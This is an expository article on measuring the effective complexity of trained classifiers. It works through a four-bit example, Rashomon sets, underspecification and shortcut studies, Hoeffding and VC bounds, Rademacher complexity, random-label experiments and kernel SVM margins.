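# Measuring the effective complexity of a trained classifier

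## Three classifiers with the same accuracy

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to a class, such as labeling a photograph "seabass" or "not seabass". The effective complexity of a trained classifier is how complicated that function is after training. The function may be far simpler than the most complicated one the same method could have produced. Effective complexity is worth measuring because many researchers expect a simpler classifier to do better on new data, and because anyone who has to vouch for a classifier would like to know what rule it follows. A test-set score doesn't settle either question, since classifiers that follow very different rules can have identical scores.

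Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, introduces the vocabulary with the example of an underwater camera that photographs whatever swims through a narrow strait so that conservationists can count the seabass. The designers choose two features (measured properties of an input): the relative size of the main object in the picture and the average brightness. They label a sample of pictures by hand. A learning algorithm takes this training data and returns a classifier from a model family, the set of all functions it could return. The family might contain every classifier that divides the size–brightness square with a straight line or, if the designers allow more functions, with a quadratic curve.

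A loss function scores each prediction. The simplest one assigns 1 to a wrong class and 0 to a right one, so its average over a set of examples is the error rate. Training usually minimizes a smoother substitute. Error on the training data is a biased guide to error on new examples, because the algorithm chose the classifier for its fit to the training data. The designers therefore keep some labelled pictures back as test data, and the share of these that the finished classifier gets right is its held-out accuracy. Because the test pictures played no part in choosing the classifier, the law of large numbers applies. Held-out accuracy approaches accuracy on the whole source as the test set grows, provided that the test pictures are drawn independently from that source.

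The generalization gap is a classifier's error on new data from the same source minus its error on the training data. Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020), in *For self-supervised learning, Rationality implies generalization, provably*, define the gap for a training method instead of a single classifier, as training accuracy minus test accuracy averaged over possible training sets. The gap widens when the algorithm overfits, returning a function that follows accidents of the sample. A program that stored every training picture with its label and answered "no seabass" to all others would make no training errors but miss every seabass in new pictures. The practical guide *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) describes the textbook view that very simple models have a small gap but fit badly, very complex ones fit the training data but fail on the test data, and good ones lie in between.

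A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that measures the similarity of two inputs. It equals the inner product of their feature vectors, which a fixed map computes from the inputs. A kernel classifier multiplies the similarity between a new input and each training example by a positive or negative weight learned in training, adds up the results, and predicts the class from the sign of the total.

### The four-bit example

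Each input has four binary features, x1, x2, x3 and x4. Two independent fair coin tosses set x1 and x3. In both the training and test data, x2 always equals x1 and x4 always equals x3. The label is x1. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses a smaller version of this setup, with two bits that always match and a function that returns the first.

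In this example, only four combinations of the input bits ever occur. Classifier A outputs x1, B outputs x2, and C outputs x1 XOR x3 XOR x4. XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. A chain of XORs, called parity, gives 1 exactly when an odd number of its bits are 1.

| Input (x1 x2 x3 x4) | Label | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0011 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
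| 1100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1111 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

C is right because x3 and x4 always match, so they cancel and leave x1. A test set of a million examples would just repeat these four inputs. All three classifiers have 100 percent held-out accuracy and no generalization gap, and more data from the same source cannot separate them. But four bits allow sixteen inputs, and the classifiers' answers differ on the other twelve.

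| Inputs | Copies that fail to match | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0001, 0010 | x3 and x4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1101, 1110 | x3 and x4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0100, 0111 | x1 and x2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1000, 1011 | x1 and x2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0101, 0110 | both pairs | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1001, 1010 | both pairs | 1 | 0 | 0 |

On each of the twelve unseen inputs, one of A, B and C disagrees with the other two, and any two of them disagree on eight of those inputs. There are 2¹² = 4,096 ways to fill in the unseen answers without error on the data. If the model family contains every function of four bits, its Rashomon set (all models whose loss is within a stated tolerance of the best) therefore has at least 4,096 members.

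A learner may return one of these classifiers rather than another by accident. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) gives an example with one bit, its exact copy, and a label equal to both. A decision tree splits the examples on one feature at a time, and either copy makes an equally good split, so the one it uses depends on a tie-breaking rule in the software. A forest of randomized trees can contain some trees that use one copy and some that use the other. A learner can also use both copies in a single function, as in another of the paper's examples, where the prediction function is ½x1 + ½x2. This function is exactly right as long as the copies match.

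*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that this also happens in large systems, where predictors with the same held-out performance often behave very differently in real-world settings. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) deliberately trained several such models on image data, using a constraint that forced them to compute different functions. These models learned predictive features that ordinary training had missed.

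### Complexity, reliance and broken copies

Which rule counts as most complex depends on how the inputs are written down. A and B each copy a single bit, while C combines three, and changing any one of them flips its output, so most people would call C the most complex. But suppose the experimenter records y = x1 XOR x3 XOR x4 in place of x1. This loses no information, since y XOR x3 XOR x4 gives x1 back. In the new coordinates, C copies the single bit y, and A is the parity of y, x3 and x4. Sterkenburg points out more generally that a one-to-one change of coordinates can alter how "wiggly" a function looks, and that trivially rewriting its formula can alter its parameter count. Calling A simpler than C therefore requires choosing a coordinate system, even though in most applications people accept the one the sensors supply.

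A and B also have the same complexity under any measure that treats the four bits alike, since swapping the names of x1 and x2 turns one into the other. They differ in reliance, which is how much a classifier's output or accuracy depends on a given feature. A relies on x1, B on x2, and C on x1, x3 and x4.

Whether a classifier depends on a feature is easy to confuse with whether the feature is informative in the data. Raskutti and colleagues call a feature functionally null if changing it alone never changes the prediction, and conditionally null if it carries no information about the label beyond what the other features carry. In the four-bit data every feature is conditionally null, because x1 and x2 each determine the label on their own, and x3 and x4 carry no information about it. But changing x3 alone always changes C's prediction, so x3 is not functionally null for C. A method for finding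 important features can therefore mislead users if it measures importance in the data when they want importance to the classifier, or the reverse.

Janzing and colleagues show how this happens with their two-bit function, which ignores the second bit, a copy of the first. The methods they examine score a feature by comparing the function's output with and without it, which requires a replacement for the missing value. If a method replaces a missing first bit with a value that normally accompanies the observed second bit, the second bit reveals the output and receives part of the credit. If the method draws the replacement from the first bit's overall distribution, regardless of the second, the second bit receives none. Janzing and colleagues argue for using the overall distribution because, in their view, the question is how the function's inputs affect its output. But the function then has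 to process combinations that never occur in the data, as it does with permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values among the examples.

The three classifiers fail under different conditions when the copies stop matching. If the label still equals x1 but x2 becomes an independent coin toss, B drops to 50 percent accuracy while A and C remain perfect. For B, x2 was a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not under the conditions of use. If x4 becomes the coin toss instead, C drops to 50 percent while A and B remain perfect. If the sensor for x1 breaks and delivers random bits while the label still matches x2, only B is still useful. The simplest-looking rule is therefore not always the safe one. Which classifier fails depends on which features it relies on and which copy breaks, and this can't be predicted from its complexity or test score.

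### Family, procedure, weights and function

Writers on the subject apply the word "complexity" to at least four different objects, and measuring the complexity of one may give little information about the others.

The capacity of a model family is the number of different labellings of the data that its members can produce between them. The family of single threshold units, which output 1 when a weighted sum of the bits exceeds a threshold, contains A and B but not C. (C outputs 0 when all bits are 0, and 1 when only x3 or only x4 is 1. If each of those bits alone lifts the sum above the threshold, both together do too, but C outputs 0 there.) *Model Complexity of Deep Learning* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference between a family and its members with the formula ax² + bx + c. The family is quadratic, but the member with a = 0 and b = c = 1 is a straight line. The paper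 informally describes capacity as the upper limit on the complexity of any member, which is not quite the same as counting labellings. A family whose only member is C can produce just one labelling of any dataset, so its capacity is the lowest possible, however complicated C may be. Sterkenburg accordingly treats capacity as independent, in a sense, of how complex the individual members look. Capacity matters most to theorists who want a guarantee, before training begins, that covers whatever function the algorithm may return.

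A training procedure is the recipe that turns a labelled dataset into a classifier, including any penalties and the rule for when to stop. Two procedures can choose from the same family of functions and behave quite differently. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives the example of a high-degree polynomial fitted with a penalty that grows with the order of each coefficient. The family includes wildly bent curves that pass through every data point, but when the points lie on a line, the procedure returns the line, because it fits equally well and has the smallest penalty. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024), a review of how test error behaves as networks grow, defines the "effective model complexity" of a procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches roughly zero training error on average. Hu and colleagues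 use the same phrase for the complexity of a single model with fixed parameters, so readers need more than the name to know which of the two a paper has measured. The complexity of a procedure matters to engineers who have to choose a training recipe and want to know how readily it will memorize noise.

Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and many settings of them can compute the same function. A threshold unit with weight 1 on x1, weight 0 elsewhere and a threshold of ½ computes A. So does a unit with weight 7 on x1 and a threshold of 3, and so does one with weight 1 on x1, weight 0.1 on x2 and a threshold of ½, where x2 never changes the answer. *Bayes Complexity of Learners vs Overfitting* (2023) calls a function easy to represent when a large region of the space of weights computes it approximately, and argues that gradient training of neural networks strongly favours such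 functions. Wilson bounds complexity by the size of the file that stores the model. The same function can take a large file or a small one, depending on the weights and their encoding. Complexity at the level of weights matters to people who compress networks and to theorists who study the region of weights around a trained solution.

Finally, the function is the table of answers itself, regardless of what produced it. *Complexity for deep neural networks and other characteristics of deep feature representations* (2020) studies one trained network at a time and holds the architecture constant to see how complexity varies with the task the network has learned. Auditors and users are concerned with the function because they have to rely on a classifier's answers and may never see its weights. Measuring the function's complexity still requires specifying which inputs count. On the four inputs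 that occur, A, B and C are the same function, so a measure that uses only those inputs must give all three the same value. A measure that distinguishes them has to use some of the other twelve, and its result will depend on how much weight it gives to inputs that nobody has observed.

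## What held-out accuracy settles and what it leaves open

Testing a classifier on fresh examples is enough to estimate how often it will be right, whatever its complexity. The test works as well for a network with a billion weights as for a one-line rule. This follows from an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963.

Let p be the classifier's true accuracy on some source of examples and p̂ the share it gets right on n test examples. If the examples are independent draws from that source, and nobody adjusts the classifier after looking at them, then for any margin ε

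P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

For 95 percent confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for the margin:

ε = √(ln(2/0.05) / 2n) ≈ √(3.69 / 2n).

With 10,000 test examples, the measured accuracy is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true accuracy. The margin grows to 4.3 points with 1,000 examples and 13.6 with 100. This bound is cautious because it holds whatever the true accuracy is. For a classifier that is right 98 percent of the time, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of about 0.3 points with 10,000 examples.

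The formula has no term for the model family, the number of weights or the shape of the function. Once the classifier is fixed, its results on the test set behave like n tosses of a coin with unknown bias p. Its results on the training set don't behave this way, because the algorithm used those examples to choose the function. A guarantee based on training error therefore has to account for capacity.

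Choosing among several finished classifiers by their test scores causes a mild form of the same problem. Dividing the 0.05 failure probability by the number of candidates gives a margin that holds for all of them at once. For 100 candidates and 10,000 examples, the margin grows from 1.4 points to 2.0. This correction doesn't cover a team that keeps revising its classifier in response to its test scores.

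Held-out accuracy is a reliable guide to a classifier's accuracy in use only if that use resembles the test. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* describes held-out validation as a contract about aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution. Aggregate accuracy can be 99 percent even if the classifier is wrong about every member of a group that makes up 1 percent of the inputs. The result may also stop holding if the distribution changes. Classifier B from the four-bit example, which copies x2, would make no errors on a test of 10,000 examples. The conclusion that it is at least 98.6 percent accurate would be correct for as long as x2 kept matching x1, and worthless afterwards. But someone who is confident that the source won't change, and who cares only about the overall error rate, needs neither a complexity measure nor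 a list of the features the classifier relies on.

### The range of reliance across good models

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman coined the term "Rashomon effect" for cases where several models fit the data equally well but suggest different explanations of it. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò et al., 2026) notes that this makes it unclear which explanation to prefer.

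The Rashomon set makes this precise. Take a model family F, a reference model f_ref (usually the best one found) and a tolerance ε. Writing R(f) for the expected loss of f, the set is

{f in F : R(f) ≤ R(f_ref) + ε}.

*CASHomon Sets* (Ewald, Binder and colleagues, 2026) allows the tolerance to be either an absolute amount or a fraction of the reference loss. With a relative tolerance of 5 percent and a reference loss of 0.20, every model in the family with a loss up to 0.21 belongs to the Rashomon set. The analyst chooses both the family and the tolerance, so two analysts with the same data can get different Rashomon sets.

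*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) introduced a way to summarize how the members of the Rashomon set differ. It measures a model's reliance on a feature by how much worse the model predicts when the feature's values are scrambled, as in permutation importance. Model class reliance is the range of this quantity over the Rashomon set, from the least reliant member to the most reliant.

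In the four-bit example, replacing x1 with a coin toss lowers A's accuracy by 50 points and leaves B's unchanged. No perfect classifier can lose more than 50 points, because half of the tosses leave the input as it was. Reliance on x1 therefore ranges from 0 to 50 points, the widest range possible here. By symmetry, so does reliance on x2.

The two ranges don't show that a perfect classifier can ignore x1 or x2 but not both. If coin tosses replace both bits, every classifier drops to 50 percent accuracy, because x3 and x4 carry no information about the label. Ewald and colleagues therefore use a "variable importance cloud", which records the importance of every feature for each model. The importances of x1 through x4 are (50, 0, 0, 0) for A, (0, 50, 0, 0) for B and (50, 0, 50, 50) for C.

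*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* contrasts model class reliance with "algorithm reliance", which compares models fitted with and without the feature. In the four-bit example, refitting without x1 doesn't reduce accuracy, because the refitted model uses x2 instead. That is the right answer for someone deciding whether to keep paying for the x1 sensor, but it would badly mislead someone who already uses A.

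A narrow range can show whether every good classifier in the family relies on the feature. If even the lowest value is high, they all do. When the range is wide, as it is here, you can learn what a particular classifier relies on only by examining it.

### Reliance in equally accurate models

Real datasets rarely contain perfect copies, so how much reliance varies among good models has to be measured. Several studies from 2026 did this, some with stronger designs than others.

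Ewald and colleagues searched for good models across several types, including decision trees, gradient-boosted trees, neural networks, support vector machines and penalized linear models. They considered 8,000 settings for each learning algorithm on nine datasets. A model counted as good if its cross-validated loss was within 5 percent of the best. One dataset, COMPAS, records whether criminal defendants reoffended. For comparison, they ran TreeFARMS, a program that finds near-optimal sparse decision trees. Among those trees, the importance of two yes/no features derived from the number of prior offences ranged from zero to the highest of any feature. The importance of one of these features was close to 0 or 1 in most of the trees, but between 0.25 and 0.6 in most models from the set of mixed model types.

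The spread among the trees is better evidence than the contrast between the two sets, because the mixed set also predicted better on this dataset. The contrast therefore combines a difference in model type with a difference in quality. Ewald and colleagues also rescaled the importances so that each model's top feature scores 1. A value of 0.5 means half as important as that model's top feature and doesn't measure a loss of accuracy. Two features derived from the same count can also partly replace each other, much as x1 and x2 do.

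The most carefully controlled comparison is in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (Bensmail, 2026). The task was to distinguish tumour from normal tissue using the activity of 1,000 genes. Bensmail split the patients into training and test groups in 100 ways and, for each split, fitted logistic regressions with 100 strengths of penalty on large weights, making 10,000 models in all. Within a split, every model saw the same patients, and logistic regression with this penalty has a single best solution, so only the penalty, not chance in training, could make the models differ.

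Mean held-out accuracy was 98.4 percent, and strongly and weakly penalized models differed by only 0.21 points. Bensmail then ranked the genes with attribution methods, which assign each input feature a score for its part in a prediction. HMGCS2 was in the top 50 in 73 of the 100 divisions for the strongly penalized models and in none for the weakly penalized ones. CCK was in the top 50 in 2 divisions for the strongly penalized models and in 87 for the weakly penalized ones. The top-50 lists from the two extremes of the penalty range shared about 34 genes.

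This could affect which experiments a laboratory runs. Bensmail simulated 50 researchers who each tried ten penalty strengths, averaged the resulting explanations and picked ten genes to follow up, leaving out the 25 that all the models had in common. Each researcher did this twice, once with a range of strong penalties and once with a range of weak ones. On average, the two shortlists shared 2.4 of their ten genes, although mean accuracy differed by only 0.06 points.

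The strongly penalized models were slightly more accurate in 96 of the 100 divisions, so accuracy did give a small reason to prefer them. The attributions came from 200 test patients near a decision boundary, who may not be typical. Bensmail also could not rule out redundancy among correlated genes as the cause of the disagreement. Duplicating one informative signal in artificial data produced the same kind of disagreement, and replacing the genes with uncorrelated combinations of them made the separate groups of explanations disappear. If redundancy is the cause, the result is a large-scale version of A and B. Choosing one copy over another does not harm prediction while the copies match, but it still matters to a biologist who reads the list of genes as a set of findings.

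Nor does every way of varying a model change its explanation. When Bensmail trained gradient-boosted trees on the same data and varied only the random seed, the explanations were nearly identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.984 under SHAP, an attribution method based on Shapley values. (A value of 1 would mean that they pointed in exactly the same direction.)

Bensmail also reconstructed a published workflow for predicting resistance to radiation from 915 tumours and refitted it on 20 resamples of the patients. On average, two refits shared about nine of their top 50 genes. This is weaker evidence about equally accurate models, because the refits were trained on different samples of the patients and their area under the ROC curve (AUC), a standard ranking measure, ranged from 0.745 to 0.883.

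*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) trained four kinds of tree ensemble and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets. It then compared the models' SHAP scores on the test inputs for which all five predicted the same class, which were 68 percent of test inputs on average. In 35.4 percent of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation between two models' scores was below 0.5. The correlation averaged 0.676 between two tree ensembles and 0.415 between a tree ensemble and the logistic regression.

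The models that the paper calls prediction-equivalent make the same predictions only on inputs selected for that agreement. XGBoost, one of the tree ensembles, averaged 82.7 percent accuracy, and the logistic regression averaged 79.2 percent. The study also used different procedures to compute SHAP scores for the tree ensembles and the logistic regression.

Its main control is doubtful too. Pairs of XGBoost models trained on the same data with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000, which Thackshanaramana takes as proof that chance in training contributes nothing. But as Bensmail notes, boosted trees are deterministic unless the program samples rows or columns at random. Thackshanaramana reports using default settings, under which XGBoost does no such sampling, so the control probably compared each model with a copy of itself. Pairs of neural networks, for which the seed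 does matter, averaged only 0.552. The study shows that explanations of the same prediction often differ between types of model, but it doesn't isolate model type as the cause.

Apicella and colleagues trained pools of 100 networks on five datasets, varying only the initial weights, only the order of the training examples, or only the units randomly switched off during training (dropout). Varying the initial weights often left fewer networks close to the best accuracy (a smaller Rashomon set), but those networks disagreed more about individual inputs. On the non-image datasets, they also generally agreed least about which features mattered most. The size of a Rashomon set is therefore a poor guide to how differently its members work.

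### Underspecification and medical shortcuts

The 2020 underspecification study by D'Amour and colleagues at Google is the best-known demonstration that classifiers with equal test scores can behave differently. A training pipeline is underspecified if it can return many predictors with equally good held-out performance. The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photograph collection, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned a larger pretrained model, BiT, 30 times. They tested all the networks on corrupted images and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives mean accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across networks in brackets.

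| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 networks had almost the same accuracy on the standard test, but their accuracy on pixelated images varied more than 20 times as much. Small differences in standard accuracy didn't reliably predict which network would be most accurate under a given corruption. Two of these networks gave different answers on 16 percent of standard images and 51 percent of ObjectNet images.

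A large difference in held-out accuracy can be informative about performance elsewhere, even though accuracy doesn't help in choosing between models that tie. In the table, BiT beats ResNet-50 by ten points on the standard test and is better on every other row. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* notes earlier findings that larger models trained on more data improve on many such tests roughly in step with their standard accuracy.

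The study's medical results support the same conclusion, but less decisively. Ten models for detecting eye disease, which differed only in the random starting point of their final training stage, varied more on images from a new type of camera than on the standard test (one-sided p = 0.007). Ten models for skin conditions varied in accuracy among patients with the same skin type. The variation was more than sampling noise would easily explain for one skin type (p = 0.03), but not for three others. The researchers call this analysis exploratory.

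Later work has narrowed down where such differences come from. The 2020 experiments changed every random element of training together, whereas Apicella and colleagues varied them one at a time. Bensmail's logistic regressions show that the differences can arise without randomness, since an ordinary tuning choice can change which features a model relies on.

Underspecification differs from the case in which accuracy favours the wrong feature. D'Amour and colleagues cite a 2019 report by Winkler and colleagues on a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the marks around lesions they judged to be cancerous, possibly using information that the photograph doesn't contain. The most accurate classifier for such photographs has to use the ink, but the ink would be missing if the classifier were used before a doctor had examined the patient. Retraining with a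 new seed would not help. The same problem would arise in the four-bit example if the x1 sensor were sometimes wrong while x2 always matched the label, because B would then score higher than A.

Two more well-known cases involve chest X-rays. Zech and colleagues reported in 2018 that networks trained to detect pneumonia often did worse on images from other hospitals than on test images from the hospitals they were trained on. Networks could also identify almost perfectly which hospital system an image came from. Because pneumonia was much more common in one hospital's images than in another's, recognizing the hospital helped to predict the diagnosis. In 2021 DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found that networks for detecting COVID-19 relied partly on text markers and patient positioning, and performed much worse on images from new hospitals than on test images from the original ones.

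### When richer tests are enough

A defender of testing can reply that further tests revealed all these failures. Nobody had to measure a network's complexity to learn that it failed on pixelated photographs. Hoeffding's inequality also applies to the new tests, so 10,000 examples from a second hospital are enough to estimate accuracy there to within 1.4 points.

D'Amour and colleagues use three kinds of stress test. A stratified test measures accuracy separately for groups within the existing data, such as patients with different skin types. A shifted test uses examples from a changed source, such as a new camera. A contrastive test changes one thing about an individual input and checks whether the output changes as it should. An input and its changed version are often called a counterfactual pair.

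Stratifying the four-bit data would achieve nothing, because x1 and x2 are equal in every example. A shifted test with x2 set by a coin toss exposes B, and so does a contrastive test that flips x2. But whoever designs these tests has to suspect x2 beforehand and know the right answer for inputs that have never occurred. If the label would follow x2 when the two bits differ, these tests would expose A instead.

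With four yes/no features, a tester can try all sixteen inputs, but thirty features allow more than a billion. Changing one feature at a time takes far fewer tests but can miss rules that depend on combinations. For example, a classifier might output x1 unless both pairs of copies fail to match, and then output the opposite. Flipping any single bit of a familiar input makes only one pair mismatch, so this classifier gives the same answers as A on every such test. A tester would have to change two bits together to expose it, and the 1,000 genes in Bensmail's data would give 499,500 pairs to try. Images are harder still because a hospital's text marker is a pattern spread over many pixels, and someone has to think of it before they can remove it.

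Testing on data from the place of intended use requires less foresight. A team that tests its pneumonia detector at a new hospital can discover that it fails without knowing why. This works only if the shortcut stops working at that hospital. If the new hospital uses the same markers in the same way, the detector will pass the test and can still fail at a hospital that doesn't.

Comparing several equally accurate models can also reveal differences nobody had thought to look for. On the ImageNet categories that also appear in ObjectNet, pairs of ResNet-50 networks disagreed on 25 percent of the standard images and 51 percent of the ObjectNet images. Counting disagreements requires no labels, and a person can then examine the disputed images for a feature that might explain them. Agreement is harder to interpret because networks trained in the same way may share a preference for the same simple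 feature, a tendency known as simplicity bias. If they do, they will all be wrong together when that feature no longer predicts the label.

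## Capacity of the model family, and the margin of a kernel classifier

Around 1970, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis found a way to base a guarantee on training error, which Hoeffding's inequality can't do, by considering every labelling of the training inputs that the model family could have fitted. If the family can match only a small fraction of the possible labellings, a good fit is evidence of a real pattern, because the family would probably have fitted arbitrary labels badly. A good fit alone is no evidence of a pattern when the family can match every labelling.

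### Shattering and VC dimension

A family shatters a set of points if, for every way of dividing the points into two classes, some member of the family makes that division. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the family is the size of the largest set it shatters. The family need not shatter every set of that size.

Straight lines in the plane have VC dimension 3. If three points form a triangle, a line can produce all eight labellings of them, either by cutting off one corner or by passing to one side of all three. For any four points, some labelling is impossible. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line can separate it from those three. If the four form a quadrilateral, no line can separate one diagonal pair from the other. In d dimensions, hyperplanes have VC dimension d + 1, so threshold units on four bits have VC dimension 5. The family of all functions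 of four bits has VC dimension 16.

VC dimension can differ from the number of adjustable parameters. The classifiers that output 1 when sin(θx) is positive have a single parameter, θ, and infinite VC dimension, because a fast enough oscillation can produce any labelling of suitably placed points.

A finite VC dimension d limits how many labellings a family can produce on n points. The limit is the number of ways to choose at most d of the points. For lines and 100 points it is 166,751, out of about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible labellings. Infinitely many lines therefore behave like a limited number of candidates, and the correction for choosing among several classifiers becomes usable again. Vapnik's version of the result is that, with probability at least 1 − η, every member of the family has a generalization gap of at most

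√[(d·(ln(2n/d) + 1) + ln(4/η)) / n].

For lines, 10,000 training examples and η = 0.05, the penalty is 5.8 percentage points. For a family with VC dimension 1,000, it is 63 points, which is useless because guessing between two classes is wrong only half the time. *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition* (Burges, 1998) starts from structural risk minimization, the strategy Vapnik built on such bounds. The designer orders families by increasing capacity and picks the one with the lowest sum of training error and penalty.

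### Fitting coin tosses

VC dimension depends on the most favourable placement of points, wherever the real inputs happen to lie. Rademacher complexity uses the actual inputs instead. Write the two classes as −1 and +1, and toss a fair coin for each training input to get random labels σ₁, …, σₙ. The empirical Rademacher complexity of a family F is

R̂(F) = E[ max over f in F of (1/n)·Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ],

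where the expectation E averages over the coin tosses. For a single classifier, the sum divided by n is the share of coin tosses it matches minus the share it misses. If the best member of the family matches 55 percent of them on average, the complexity is 0.10. A family that can fit every labelling has complexity 1. A family with only one member has complexity 0.

Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, proved that with probability at least 1 − δ every member of the family satisfies

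error on new data ≤ training error + R(F) + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where R(F) is the average of R̂(F) over possible samples. (They include a factor of 2 in their definition, which this version leaves out.) With a complexity of 0.10, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 10 points plus 1.2. They also showed that this bound is never much worse than the VC bound and can be considerably better.

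A single set of coin tosses is enough to estimate the complexity when n is large, but finding the member that fits them best is a hard optimization problem for most interesting families. Bartlett and Mendelson therefore derived rules for bounding the complexity of large families from that of simpler parts. Taking weighted averages of a family's members does not increase its complexity, so the score of a committee of a thousand one-split decision trees has no more Rademacher complexity than one such tree. In their bound for larger decision trees, each leaf adds at most the share of training examples it classifies correctly, so leaves with few examples add little. For two-layer neural networks, their bound depends on the size of the weights and has no term for the number of hidden units.

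### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) in effect ran the coin-toss test on large networks. They replaced every label in CIFAR10, a collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, with a random one. They then trained standard image networks with the same settings they would use with the true labels. The table gives accuracy in percent for networks trained without weight penalties or artificially varied images.

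| Network | Weights | True labels, training | True labels, test | Random labels, training | Random labels, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

The networks took only a small constant factor longer to fit the random labels than the true ones. They also fitted images of pure noise. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.2 percent training accuracy on random labels.

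Zhang and colleagues infer that the Rademacher complexity of such a family, in a two-class version of the task, must be close to 1. The bound on the gap is then at least 100 points, which would hold for any classifier. A stronger objection is that Inception's gap was 14 points with true labels and 90 with random ones, though the network, the images and the training method were the same. Any measure that depends only on these must have the same value in both cases. Capacity also does not help in choosing between architectures, since all four networks fit random labels almost perfectly while their accuracy on real test images ranged from 51 to 86 percent.

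*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) states the inference in reverse. If the set of functions effectively available to these networks were simple, the gap between training and test error would have to be small. Test error is high on random labels, so a small gap would require a high training error. The experiment found almost no training error, which implies that the set is not simple.

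Explicit penalties only sometimes shrink the family in practice. AlexNet with a penalty on large weights failed to fit the random labels, but Inception on ImageNet still reached 91 percent accuracy on them with both a weight penalty and dropout. With the true labels, the networks predicted well without any penalty. The networks' size alone makes it unsurprising that they can fit random labels. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n distinct inputs with d features. For their cropped CIFAR10 images that is 102,352 weights, and the smallest network in the table has nearly twelve times as many.

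The experiment rules out explanations based on everything the network could have fitted, but not explanations based on what it did fit. It also doesn't show that large networks learn complicated functions from real labels, since an upper bound of 100 points is compatible with any gap, however small. Kernel classifiers are a good place to look for a measure of what a network did fit, because their solutions have an exact formula.

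### The kernel trick, the margin and the norm

A linear classifier can have curved boundaries in the original feature space if its inputs include products of the original features. If we write the four bits of the earlier example with −1 in place of 1 and +1 in place of 0, the parity of several bits is their product, so classifier C is x1·x3·x4. No threshold unit on the raw bits computes C, but a linear classifier given three-way products can compute it from just one of them.

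Computing all the products quickly becomes impractical, since 1,000 genes give more than 166 million products of up to three different genes. The kernel trick avoids listing them by using the kernel k(x, z) = (1 + x·z)³. This kernel equals an inner product between two long vectors that contain these products, but calculating it takes only the inner product of x and z, one addition and one cube. A training method that uses only inner products can therefore work in the space of these long vectors without writing any of them down.

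The support vector machine (SVM) is the best-known method of this kind. It gives each input a score f(x), the inner product of the input's feature vector with a weight vector w, and predicts the class from the score's sign. (Most versions also add a constant, which changes little here.) If some w separates the training classes perfectly, we can scale it so that the closest example has a score of +1 or −1. The distance from that example to the boundary in feature space is then 1/‖w‖. This distance is the margin, γ, and the SVM chooses the w that maximizes it.

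The length ‖w‖, which is small exactly when the margin is wide, is also the norm of the function f in the kernel's function space. It limits how fast the score can change, because the scores of two inputs differ by at most the norm times the distance between their feature vectors. If f(x) = Σ aᵢ k(xᵢ, x), the squared norm is Σ aᵢaⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ), summed over all pairs of training examples, so it can be calculated from the kernel matrix K, the table of similarities between training examples.

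Real classes overlap, so the usual SVM allows violations. It minimizes

λ‖f‖² + (1/n)·Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)),

where yᵢ is the label, −1 or +1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term, the hinge loss, is zero for an example with a score of at least 1 on the correct side. The solution is a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples, and many of the weights can be exactly zero. The examples with nonzero weights are the support vectors. They lie on the margin, inside it, or on the wrong side of the boundary.

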